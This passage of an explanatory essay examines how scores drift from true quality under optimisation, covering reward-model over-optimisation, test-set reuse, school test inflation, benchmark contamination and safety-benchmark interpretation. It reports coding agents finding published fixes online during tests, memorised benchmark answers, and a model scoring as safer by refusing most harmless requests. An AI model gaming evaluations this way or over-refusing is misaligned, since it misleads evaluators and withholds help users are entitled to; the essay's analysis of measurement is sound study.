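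These results assume that error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. With normal variables, the fraction in the selection formula becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. Selection still raises quality unless c is below −a, which is possible only if the error varies more than quality does. In another of their examples, poor candidates tend to have the largest errors, so selection drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. This example suggests that the link between error and quality can matter as much as the relative thickness of the tails, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats as the main factor in whether optimisation helps.

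Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. They examined the scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and searched for strings with extreme scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, which is reassuring for those two models, although later ones could differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of n answers avoids the most severe failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though that class excludes power laws.

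### Using one test set many times

Most developers use the same test set again and again. Suppose its n items are a random sample from the target population and each answer is either right or wrong. For one candidate, the chance that its score is more than x away from its true level is at most 2e^(−2nx²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With k candidates, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to d and solving for x gives

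x = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

so all k scores lie within x of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − d. With 500 items and d = 0.05, the margin is 6 points for one candidate, 10 points for 1,000 and 13 points for a million. The number of candidates matters so little because it enters through a logarithm.

The bound applies only if the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any score. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers came from coin tosses, so nobody can really do better than 50%. A developer submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and learns only the total score of each. By luck, some sheets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average across all the sheets to 51.8%. The developer then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets.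 The slight advantages add up, and this final sheet gets about 87% right, though it would be expected to get only 50% right on new questions of the same kind.

The final sheet is only candidate number 1,001, yet its score is 37 points too high, far outside the 10-point margin. Different scores along the way would have led the developer to a different final sheet, so a valid bound would have to cover the vast number of sheets that could have resulted. Gains that come from choosing changes by their score on the same test set are known as adaptive overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that they can arise easily even on a held-out set, which developers keep apart from the training data. Adding test items helps less when choices are adaptive. For candidates fixed in advance, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of k. For adaptive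 choices, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), it has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions the analyst asks of the data, even with the best protection that can be computed in reasonable time.

Real developers may do much better than the worst case. They rarely try to decode the answers from the scores. They change a model because they have reason to think the change will improve it, and a real improvement will also help on new questions. Successive versions also give many of the same answers, so 1,000 versions have far fewer chances to score well by luck than 1,000 random answer sheets.

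A developer who only keeps or drops each version also uses little of the information in its score. Suppose that at most ten of the 1,000 versions beat the previous best, and that the developer reacts to nothing else. The number of possible histories is then small enough that the same type of bound gives a margin of about 25 points on 500 items. That margin is still wide, but it is a worst case. Methods that limit what each score reveals rely on the same principle. Only a fresh test can show how much developers lose in practice. None of these bounds helps if the items never represented the target population.

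### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-studied case in AI is the training of chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The compared answers are a comparison population, often taken from the chatbot before this training. The more the training changes the chatbot, the less its answers resemble the ones people compared.

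In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect score. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. To optimise, they either picked the best of n answers or used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to earn higher scores.

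The amount of optimisation was measured here as KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from where they started. For the best of n answers it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants that depend on the method and on the proxy:

| Method | Gold score | Peak at | Height of the peak |
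|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) |

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Setting the slope of each gold-score curve to zero gives its peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n selection would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

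One of their riddles, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect imperfectly. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge. Among 100 it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. But among 30,000 it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

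Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original chatbot. Penalising that distance only had the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors couldn't have caused it, because expected quality then always rises with the score. Heavy-tailed errors might have, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from extremal Goodhart. The gold labels also came from a model, so the study doesn't measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

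*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how the amount of data affects the peak gold score, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in M. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The paper's theory also limits the gain to a multiple of √K, where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. It follows that K should grow only about as fast as ln M. With a larger K, the developer risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

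Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared AI judges that give an immediate verdict on two stories with judges that first write out their reasoning. On a fixed set of stories by human writers, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often. But when the verdicts were used to train a story-writing model, the gold model rated the writer trained by the immediate judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with an accuracy of 79.2%, also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was therefore a poor guide to how well it could train a writer once its verdicts had begun to change the stories.

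There are reasons to doubt this gold model, however. It came from the same family as the judges and, like the quick judges, gave its verdicts immediately, which may have favoured them. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare some of the stories, the writers trained by quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, a writer trained by a quick judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

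A developer can also renew the comparison population by collecting comparisons of the current chatbot's answers and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning curve implies that covering the same distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold score by βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the eleventh adds less than 0.1βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation across many training methods and model sizes and notes that the benefit of retraining diminishes.

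### When people know the rule

Members of a comparison population may react to how they are measured. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, so announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

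Strategic classification is the study of such reactions when somebody sorts people or organisations by a known rule. Suppose an inspectorate passes every school that scores at least 60 on a fixed reading test. Coaching costs a school 1 unit for each point it adds to the score, without improving anyone's reading, and a pass is worth 5 units. Every school between 55 and 60 will coach its pupils up to 60. If the inspectorate foresees this, it can raise the pass mark to 65, so that only schools that would score at least 60 without coaching will pass. But schools between 60 and 65 now have to pay for coaching to pass, even though they already met the original standard.

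The problem gets worse if some schools can coach more cheaply. Suppose rich schools pay half as much per point and so add 10 points. A pass mark of 65 then admits rich schools from a real level of 55, while a mark of 70 fails poor schools whose real level is 64, so no single pass mark is right for both. If the costs and motives are known, however, a designer can plan for the reaction. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives an exact formula for how far an agent's behaviour shifts once it knows the rule for scoring its reports, and treats the choice of rule as a way to control that shift.

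A prediction can change the population even if nobody is trying to pass a test, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the journey time on a road is 40 minutes minus half the time a travel app forecasts, because drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If the app forecasts 40 minutes, the journey takes 20. The developer updates the forecast to 20, drivers come back, and the journey takes 30. Further updates give 25, then 27.5, and eventually settle at about 26.7, where the forecast matches the journey time it produces. If drivers reacted more than twice as strongly, the forecasts would swing further apart with each update. A stable, accurate forecast also may not be the one that gives the shortest journeys.

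A fixed set of past data can't reveal such reactions, because the people in it have already acted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommendation system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The designers know the users' original taste but underestimate how fast it changes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on the measure produced less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best version did. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as proof that real systems behave this way, but it does show that a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring version will satisfy users.

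### Where optimisation still helps

Optimising a proxy is still often worthwhile. The search over 1,000 versions found a real gain of 4.6 points, and the gold score in the reward-model experiments rose before it fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that if a proxy contains only limited information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable optimiser will cause a catastrophe by maximising it. But however limited the information is, some proxy will still improve on the current state of affairs if the optimiser is constrained enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law establishes that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how much is safe in a given case.

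A score is most likely to keep tracking quality under optimisation when candidates differ much more in quality than in luck, and when large errors in the score are rare and unrelated to quality. It also helps if the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the quality it measures. If the Texarkana contractors had known only that the test would draw on thousands of possible items, teaching the children to read would probably have been the easier way to earn the money.

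A developer who watches only the score can't tell when optimisation has gone too far, because the score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. To find the turning point, the developer needs a second measurement that was not used in the optimisation.

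## How much of a gain on a fixed test survives on a new one?

The most direct way to check a gain is to build a new test the same way as the old one, give it to the same subjects and compare the results. Teachers can't have coached pupils for a test that didn't exist yet, and developers can't have tuned a model to it. An improvement that also appears on the new test is therefore much more likely to be real.

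Scores can fall on a new test even when the gain survives. Suppose last year's model got 70% on the old test and this year's got 80%. If they get 60% and 70% on the new test, both scores have fallen by 10 points but the whole gain has survived, and the new questions are probably just harder. If they get 70% and 74%, only 4 of the 10 points have survived. A researcher who gives the new test only to this year's model will see a fall in either case and won't know what caused it.

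### Every state above average

In the 1980s American elementary schools used commercial achievement tests to compare themselves with the rest of the country. Before selling a test, the publisher gave it to a supposedly representative sample of pupils, the norm group, and called that group's middle score the 50th percentile. Most publishers tested a new norm group only every eight to ten years, so schools compared each new class with the same norm group for years.

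John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, found it odd that the state's third graders ranked at the 65th percentile when the state was near the bottom of the country for income and college entrance scores. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reports his survey of all 50 states. No state was below the norm at elementary level, apart from an occasional grade or subject. All 32 states that tested pupils statewide were above it. In each of the other 18, Cannell's group telephoned the largest districts, and most of those it reached were above the norm. Of the 3,503 districts with results, 82% were above. Cannell estimated that the national figure for districts would exceed 90%, since his data came mostly from poorer southern states, and that 70% of pupils were above the norm (Education Week, 1987). People came to call this the Lake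 Wobegon effect, after Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average (Los Angeles Times, *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*).

The result is mathematically possible, because every pupil today could do better than a group from ten years ago. Education Week (1988) reported that test publishers thought pupils had improved since the norms were set. Cannell thought the norms had been too low from the start, because the norm group had no special preparation and included more special education pupils than schools later tested. He also thought schools had built the unchanging questions into their lessons. In terms of the identity for measured change, the publishers attributed the result to real change, while Cannell attributed it to composition, adaptation and a faulty starting point.

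Cannell had some good evidence against the publishers. Three tests had new norms in the mid-1980s, and nearly all the results from states that used them were above the 50th percentile in the first year, before the norms could have gone out of date. His evidence for coaching was weaker. The three states that rotated their questions or the schools they sampled reported no improvement the previous year, while all the states that reused a commercial test reported gains. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old test with a five-year-old one, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. But newer norms might account for part of that fall, and West Virginia had changed tests without a significant drop. Cannell suspected that some newer tests were simply easier.

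Researchers soon confirmed the main finding with more rigorous methods, according to *Educational Leadership* (1992). Its cause remained in dispute. Phelps (2005), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, rejected the common view that high stakes had inflated the scores. He found that artificial gains were, if anything, associated with low stakes, and were larger in states whose pupils generally did badly. A survey of published averages can't settle the dispute, because the states used different tests, norms and rules about which pupils to include.

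### A district that changed its test

Giving the same children an unfamiliar test is a better way to check the coaching explanation. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district used a multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to Test B, a similar test with norms seven years newer. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 of the district's third graders in 36 schools.

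The scores are in grade equivalents, so a score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade. That was the national median for the time of year when the district tested.

| Year | Maths test | Middle school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
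| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |
| 1990 | The same Test C results on newer norms | 3.7 |

By 1990, the district's pupils scored four months lower on Test C than pupils had in 1986, although to parents the district seemed to have slipped when it changed tests and then recovered. When Koretz and colleagues adjusted Test C to norms about as old as Test B's, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Its score on Test C, which teachers no longer prepared pupils for, was about the same as the district's score on Test B when that test was new to teachers. The two tests' scales don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that little or none of the gain on Test B since 1987 carried over to Test C.

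Comparing individual pupils leads to the same conclusion. Among those who took both tests in 1990, the median maths rank was the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

Low motivation on a test that didn't count probably wasn't a serious problem. To check for it, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same specification, a few weeks after the official test. The median scores on the two forms were within a month of each other. This also suggests that teachers had adapted to the kind of content and question that Test B used, rather than mainly drilling the exact questions, as in Texarkana. If they had mainly drilled the questions, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, unless the extra practice made up for it. A district that used a parallel form as its new test would therefore have wrongly concluded that its scores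 were sound.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that matched Test B in content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. They allowed for its difficulty by trying it out in two other districts. Pupils scored lower on it than on Test B, by 15 percentile points (seven months) in maths and 7 points (three months) in reading.

The smaller loss in reading makes sense because reading scores had risen less. The median school's reading score on Test B rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, and its 1990 score on Test C was about the same as on Test B. A changing school population doesn't explain the maths results. Scores on Test C tended to fall further at schools where minority enrolment had risen, but enrolment across the sample had hardly changed. These early findings come from one grade in one district, so they can't show how common the problem was elsewhere.

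### Rebuilt image tests

In machine learning, the corresponding worry was that researchers had spent years tuning models to the same test images. Throughout the 2010s, developers of image classifiers competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using photographs from the original sources and giving labellers the original instructions. They tested a wide range of models from the previous decade on the new sets.

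They split the fall in a model's score into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how far the old score exceeds the model's accuracy on all images of the old kind because developers tuned the model to that particular test set. The distribution gap is the model's accuracy on images of the old kind minus its accuracy on images of the new kind, so it is positive if the new images are harder. Sampling error comes from chance in which images end up in the new set, and with 10,000 new ImageNet images it is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point.

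Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Results for a single model can't show how much of its fall comes from each of the first two gaps, but results for many models can help. Later models generally lost less than early ones, even though they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had caused the fall, they should have lost more.

| Test | Model | Old images | New images |
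|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| | *Gain* | *12.8 points* | *22.4 points* |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| | *Gain* | *26.4 points* | *28.2 points* |

Across all the models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set, so gains were larger on the new sets than on the old ones. The models also ranked in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates. That is a little unsettling, because they had followed the original procedure closely, and small choices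 about which pictures to keep still lowered the scores by as much as five years of progress had raised them.

The slopes depend partly on the scale, but the order of the models is the same on either scale, so the order is stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate slightly less than doubled, so the best model looks the most affected when error rates are compared. Nearly a decade of reuse had evidently done much less harm than the worst-case bound for adaptive choices allows.

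### New arithmetic problems

Language models brought a different risk, because their developers train them on internet text, which can include a test's questions and answers. GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was one of the most widely used tests of reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to find out whether models had learned GSM8k's answers. They kept the new problems private.

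"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" did more than most studies to check that its new test wasn't harder than the old one, GSM8k. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so couldn't have been trained on its answers, did about equally well on both sets.

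The worst models still did 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time did almost as well as on the old ones. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new set, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the models' developers had mainly been gaming the old one.

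Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word also tended to have a larger drop in score from GSM8k to the new problems, as one would expect if they had memorised some of GSM8k. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A model whose score drops may still be able to reason. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

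The leading models may have avoided the gap because their developers were more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no gap, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination distorts a score most when the questions are still hard for the model. By mid-2024 the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k, which left little room for contamination to raise their scores.

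### SWE-bench Verified

The tasks on SWE-bench were still hard. Each is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of whether models could solve real software problems, and scores on them soon became standard in announcements of new models.

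In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test.

OpenAI's auditors picked the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's earlier models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task asked for a new feature in a code-analysis tool, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out. The remaining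 faulty tasks had other problems.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, so it represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The audited tasks were selected because models failed them, and this will have picked up far more faulty tests than a random sample would. The true proportion for the whole benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The most likely fault in those is a test so lenient that wrong solutions pass, rather than one that rejects correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the group's earlier estimate of the error rate as 5–10%.

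If models couldn't pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, they could not score above 83.6% without it, so the leading models, at 80.9%, had almost no room left to improve. But some models evidently had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks amount to 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months, although OpenAI didn't show that the gain came from them.

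OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to get them to reveal what they remembered. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and solution when given only the task's number. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

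These examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many, because OpenAI published selected cases and no overall rate. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out, though OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so this evidence is not enough to tell whether a score of 80.9% overstates or understates coding ability.

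### Why the replacement couldn't measure the inflation

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In 2025 the best models had scored about 23% on it, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference of almost 50 points can't show how much the older scores were inflated, because the new benchmark's developers had chosen harder tasks, many of which required changes to several files.

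Researchers can distinguish the possible causes of such a drop with the right comparisons. If the new questions are harder, scores should also fall for models too old to have seen either test. Contamination mainly affects models trained after the questions became public, and its effect should be strongest on questions the models can recite. That last sign can mislead, however. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research on two older coding tests in which models did far better on the problems that most resembled their training data, but part of that gap could arise because common problems are easier. Adaptive overfitting can happen without a leak, and it should get worse as developers try more versions against the same test set.

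Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI then repaired the benchmark, correcting 391 of the tasks and discarding 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). They rewrote unclear instructions, then had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution attempt the rewritten version. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.4% without internet access.

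Removing bad tasks accounts for only part of the rise in scores after the repairs. The 27 tasks with rewritten instructions included 18 that no system the researchers tried had solved, and all the leading systems could now solve 15 of those 18. A new test can therefore show that the old one understated the models' abilities. Even so, the 99.4% may include some memorised answers, because the solutions were public before the developers trained these models.

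### Coding agents with and without the internet

Modern coding systems can run commands and search the web, so they may find an answer during the test even if they never saw it in training. The coding company Cursor measured how much this matters by running the same models on the same tasks under two conditions. In one, models had the usual access to the internet and to the project's history, which sometimes contained the later fix. In the other, Cursor removed the history and blocked the network, except for downloads from approved software libraries. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives the original figures.

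| SWE-Bench Pro | Usual conditions | Strict conditions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | Under 1 point |

Neither harder questions nor memorisation can explain the fall, because the tasks were identical and memorised answers are available with or without a network connection. Blocking the network may also have kept models from reading ordinary documentation, as a programmer would, so some of the lost points may not represent copied answers. Still, a model that Cursor used to review the transcripts judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually by finding the corrected file on the web.

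Counting copied answers exaggerates how much copying inflated a score, because the model could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Rerunning the tasks without access to the answers gives a better estimate. If Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks and looked up the answer in 63% of those, it looked up answers for about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points without access, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks it had looked up. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published solution on 351 tasks it passed, but still passed 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked.

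The gain from one model to the next shrank by a larger proportion than the scores did. Cursor also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. With both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the usual conditions but by 6.0 under strict conditions, so only about 40% of the gain survived. On ImageNet, scores fell but the gains survived. The newer Opus model was much more inclined than the older one to look up answers, whereas the newer image classifiers had no such advantage. Jain adds that the size of these gaps depends on the instructions, as models tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

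### When the order of models holds

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and says he has studied why they drove progress anyway. One explanation is that rankings are stable. A researcher can tell which of two designs is better without knowing the true accuracy of either, so a benchmark can guide a field well even if every score on it is too high.

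Model rankings carry over reliably to a new test only when the old scores are inflated by similar amounts. If model A leads model B by 3 points on the old test, it stays ahead on the new one if it loses less than 3 points more than B does. On ImageNet, most models lost 11 to 13 points, and the best and weakest were far apart, so the order could hardly change. On GSM8k, some models lost 8% and others nothing, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

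In Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, the ranking was stable near the top but changed a great deal lower down. Of 18 combinations of model and effort level, the top three were the same in both conditions, and so were the members of the top seven. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. Composer went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus to 4.5 points behind. The rank correlation across all 18 is 0.76, which is high enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to choose between models ranked close together.

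School rankings were at least as fragile in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied. In maths, 5 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, one of them more than three years lower, while another 5 did better on Test C. Parents who used the official results to choose a school could easily have picked one that had only prepared its pupils better for Test B.

Models can also change rank without any cheating or tuning if the new test has a different mix of easy and hard items. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2%. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classed as hard, Gemini scored 58.8% and Sonnet 88.2%. They chose those tasks partly because several families of models had failed them. That may have put some models at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 29-point gap. A buyer with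 mostly routine work could reasonably choose either model, but the hard tasks are a much better guide for a buyer with difficult work.

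## Do rising scores on safety tests mean safer models?

Developers test the safety of AI models much as they test their ability. They collect a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for criminal advice or hateful jokes, and count how often the model's answers break their rules. The prompts are the comparison population, standing for everything that users will ask the model. In ordinary use only a few answers in 10,000 may break the rules, so a test made of ordinary requests would have to be very large to catch many violations. Developers therefore fill their tests with difficult prompts, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

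OpenAI is a useful example because it publishes safety results with its new models, in documents called system cards, and has twice had to build a harder set of prompts.

### Three sets of prompts

By December 2024, OpenAI's Standard set was saturated. OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 99% of the prompts and o1, a newer model, to all of them, so the set couldn't show whether the next model was any safer. OpenAI had already written a Challenging set, on which GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1 scored 92%. It later introduced the Production Benchmarks, built around real conversations that its models had handled badly.

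The table shows the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules. The later rows come from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The July 2026 figures are simple averages of eight categories.

| Card | Set | Acceptable answers | Change in the set or the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Standard | GPT-4o 99%, o1 100% | |
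| December 2024 | Challenging | GPT-4o 71.3%, o1 92% | Harder prompts |
| April 2025 | Challenging | o1 92%, o3 92%, o4-mini 90% | None announced |
| July 2026 | Production Benchmarks | GPT-5.1 91.6%, GPT-5.2 95.3%, GPT-5.4 95.4%, GPT-5.5 93.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.0% | New prompts, taken from failures in use |
| September 2026 | Production Benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra on par with GPT-5.6 Sol or better | Scoring covers the model's actions as well as its answers |

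Scores for o3 and GPT-5.1 are almost the same, but the two models answered different prompts, so the scores don't show whether OpenAI made progress between them. Even scores on sets with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, gives that model 82.7% on hate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, gives the same model 100%. The August table lists later versions of GPT-5.5 Instant separately, so the model probably hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and prompts change over time and that readers should compare only scores within one table. In the identity for measured change, a gain from a new grader is a change in recording.

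Some categories are also very small. The extremism category in the April 2025 card had only 30 prompts, so o4-mini's score of 93% meant it got two wrong. In the July 2026 table, every score for gore is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that the category has about 65 conversations. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's 70.8% and GPT-5.5's 80.0% differ by six answers.

A model can also get a high safety score by refusing too much. On a test that combined pictures with text, GPT-4o's answers were acceptable 99% of the time and o1's 96%, so GPT-4o looked slightly safer. But GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests, while o1 answered 96%. OpenAI published both measures, but a reader who saw only the first would probably have preferred the wrong model.

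### Repairing known failures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says of the Production Benchmarks: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The later cards repeat this warning. It applies to changes in the score as well as its level, because a new model can do well on a set of its predecessors' failures simply by having different weaknesses, as the earlier calculation showed.

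The scores are better evidence that a developer has repaired a known fault. GPT-5.5 Instant did badly on three categories when OpenAI released it in May 2026, and OpenAI updated the model later that month. The August card tested all the versions together:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant at release | After the May update | After the June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
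| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |

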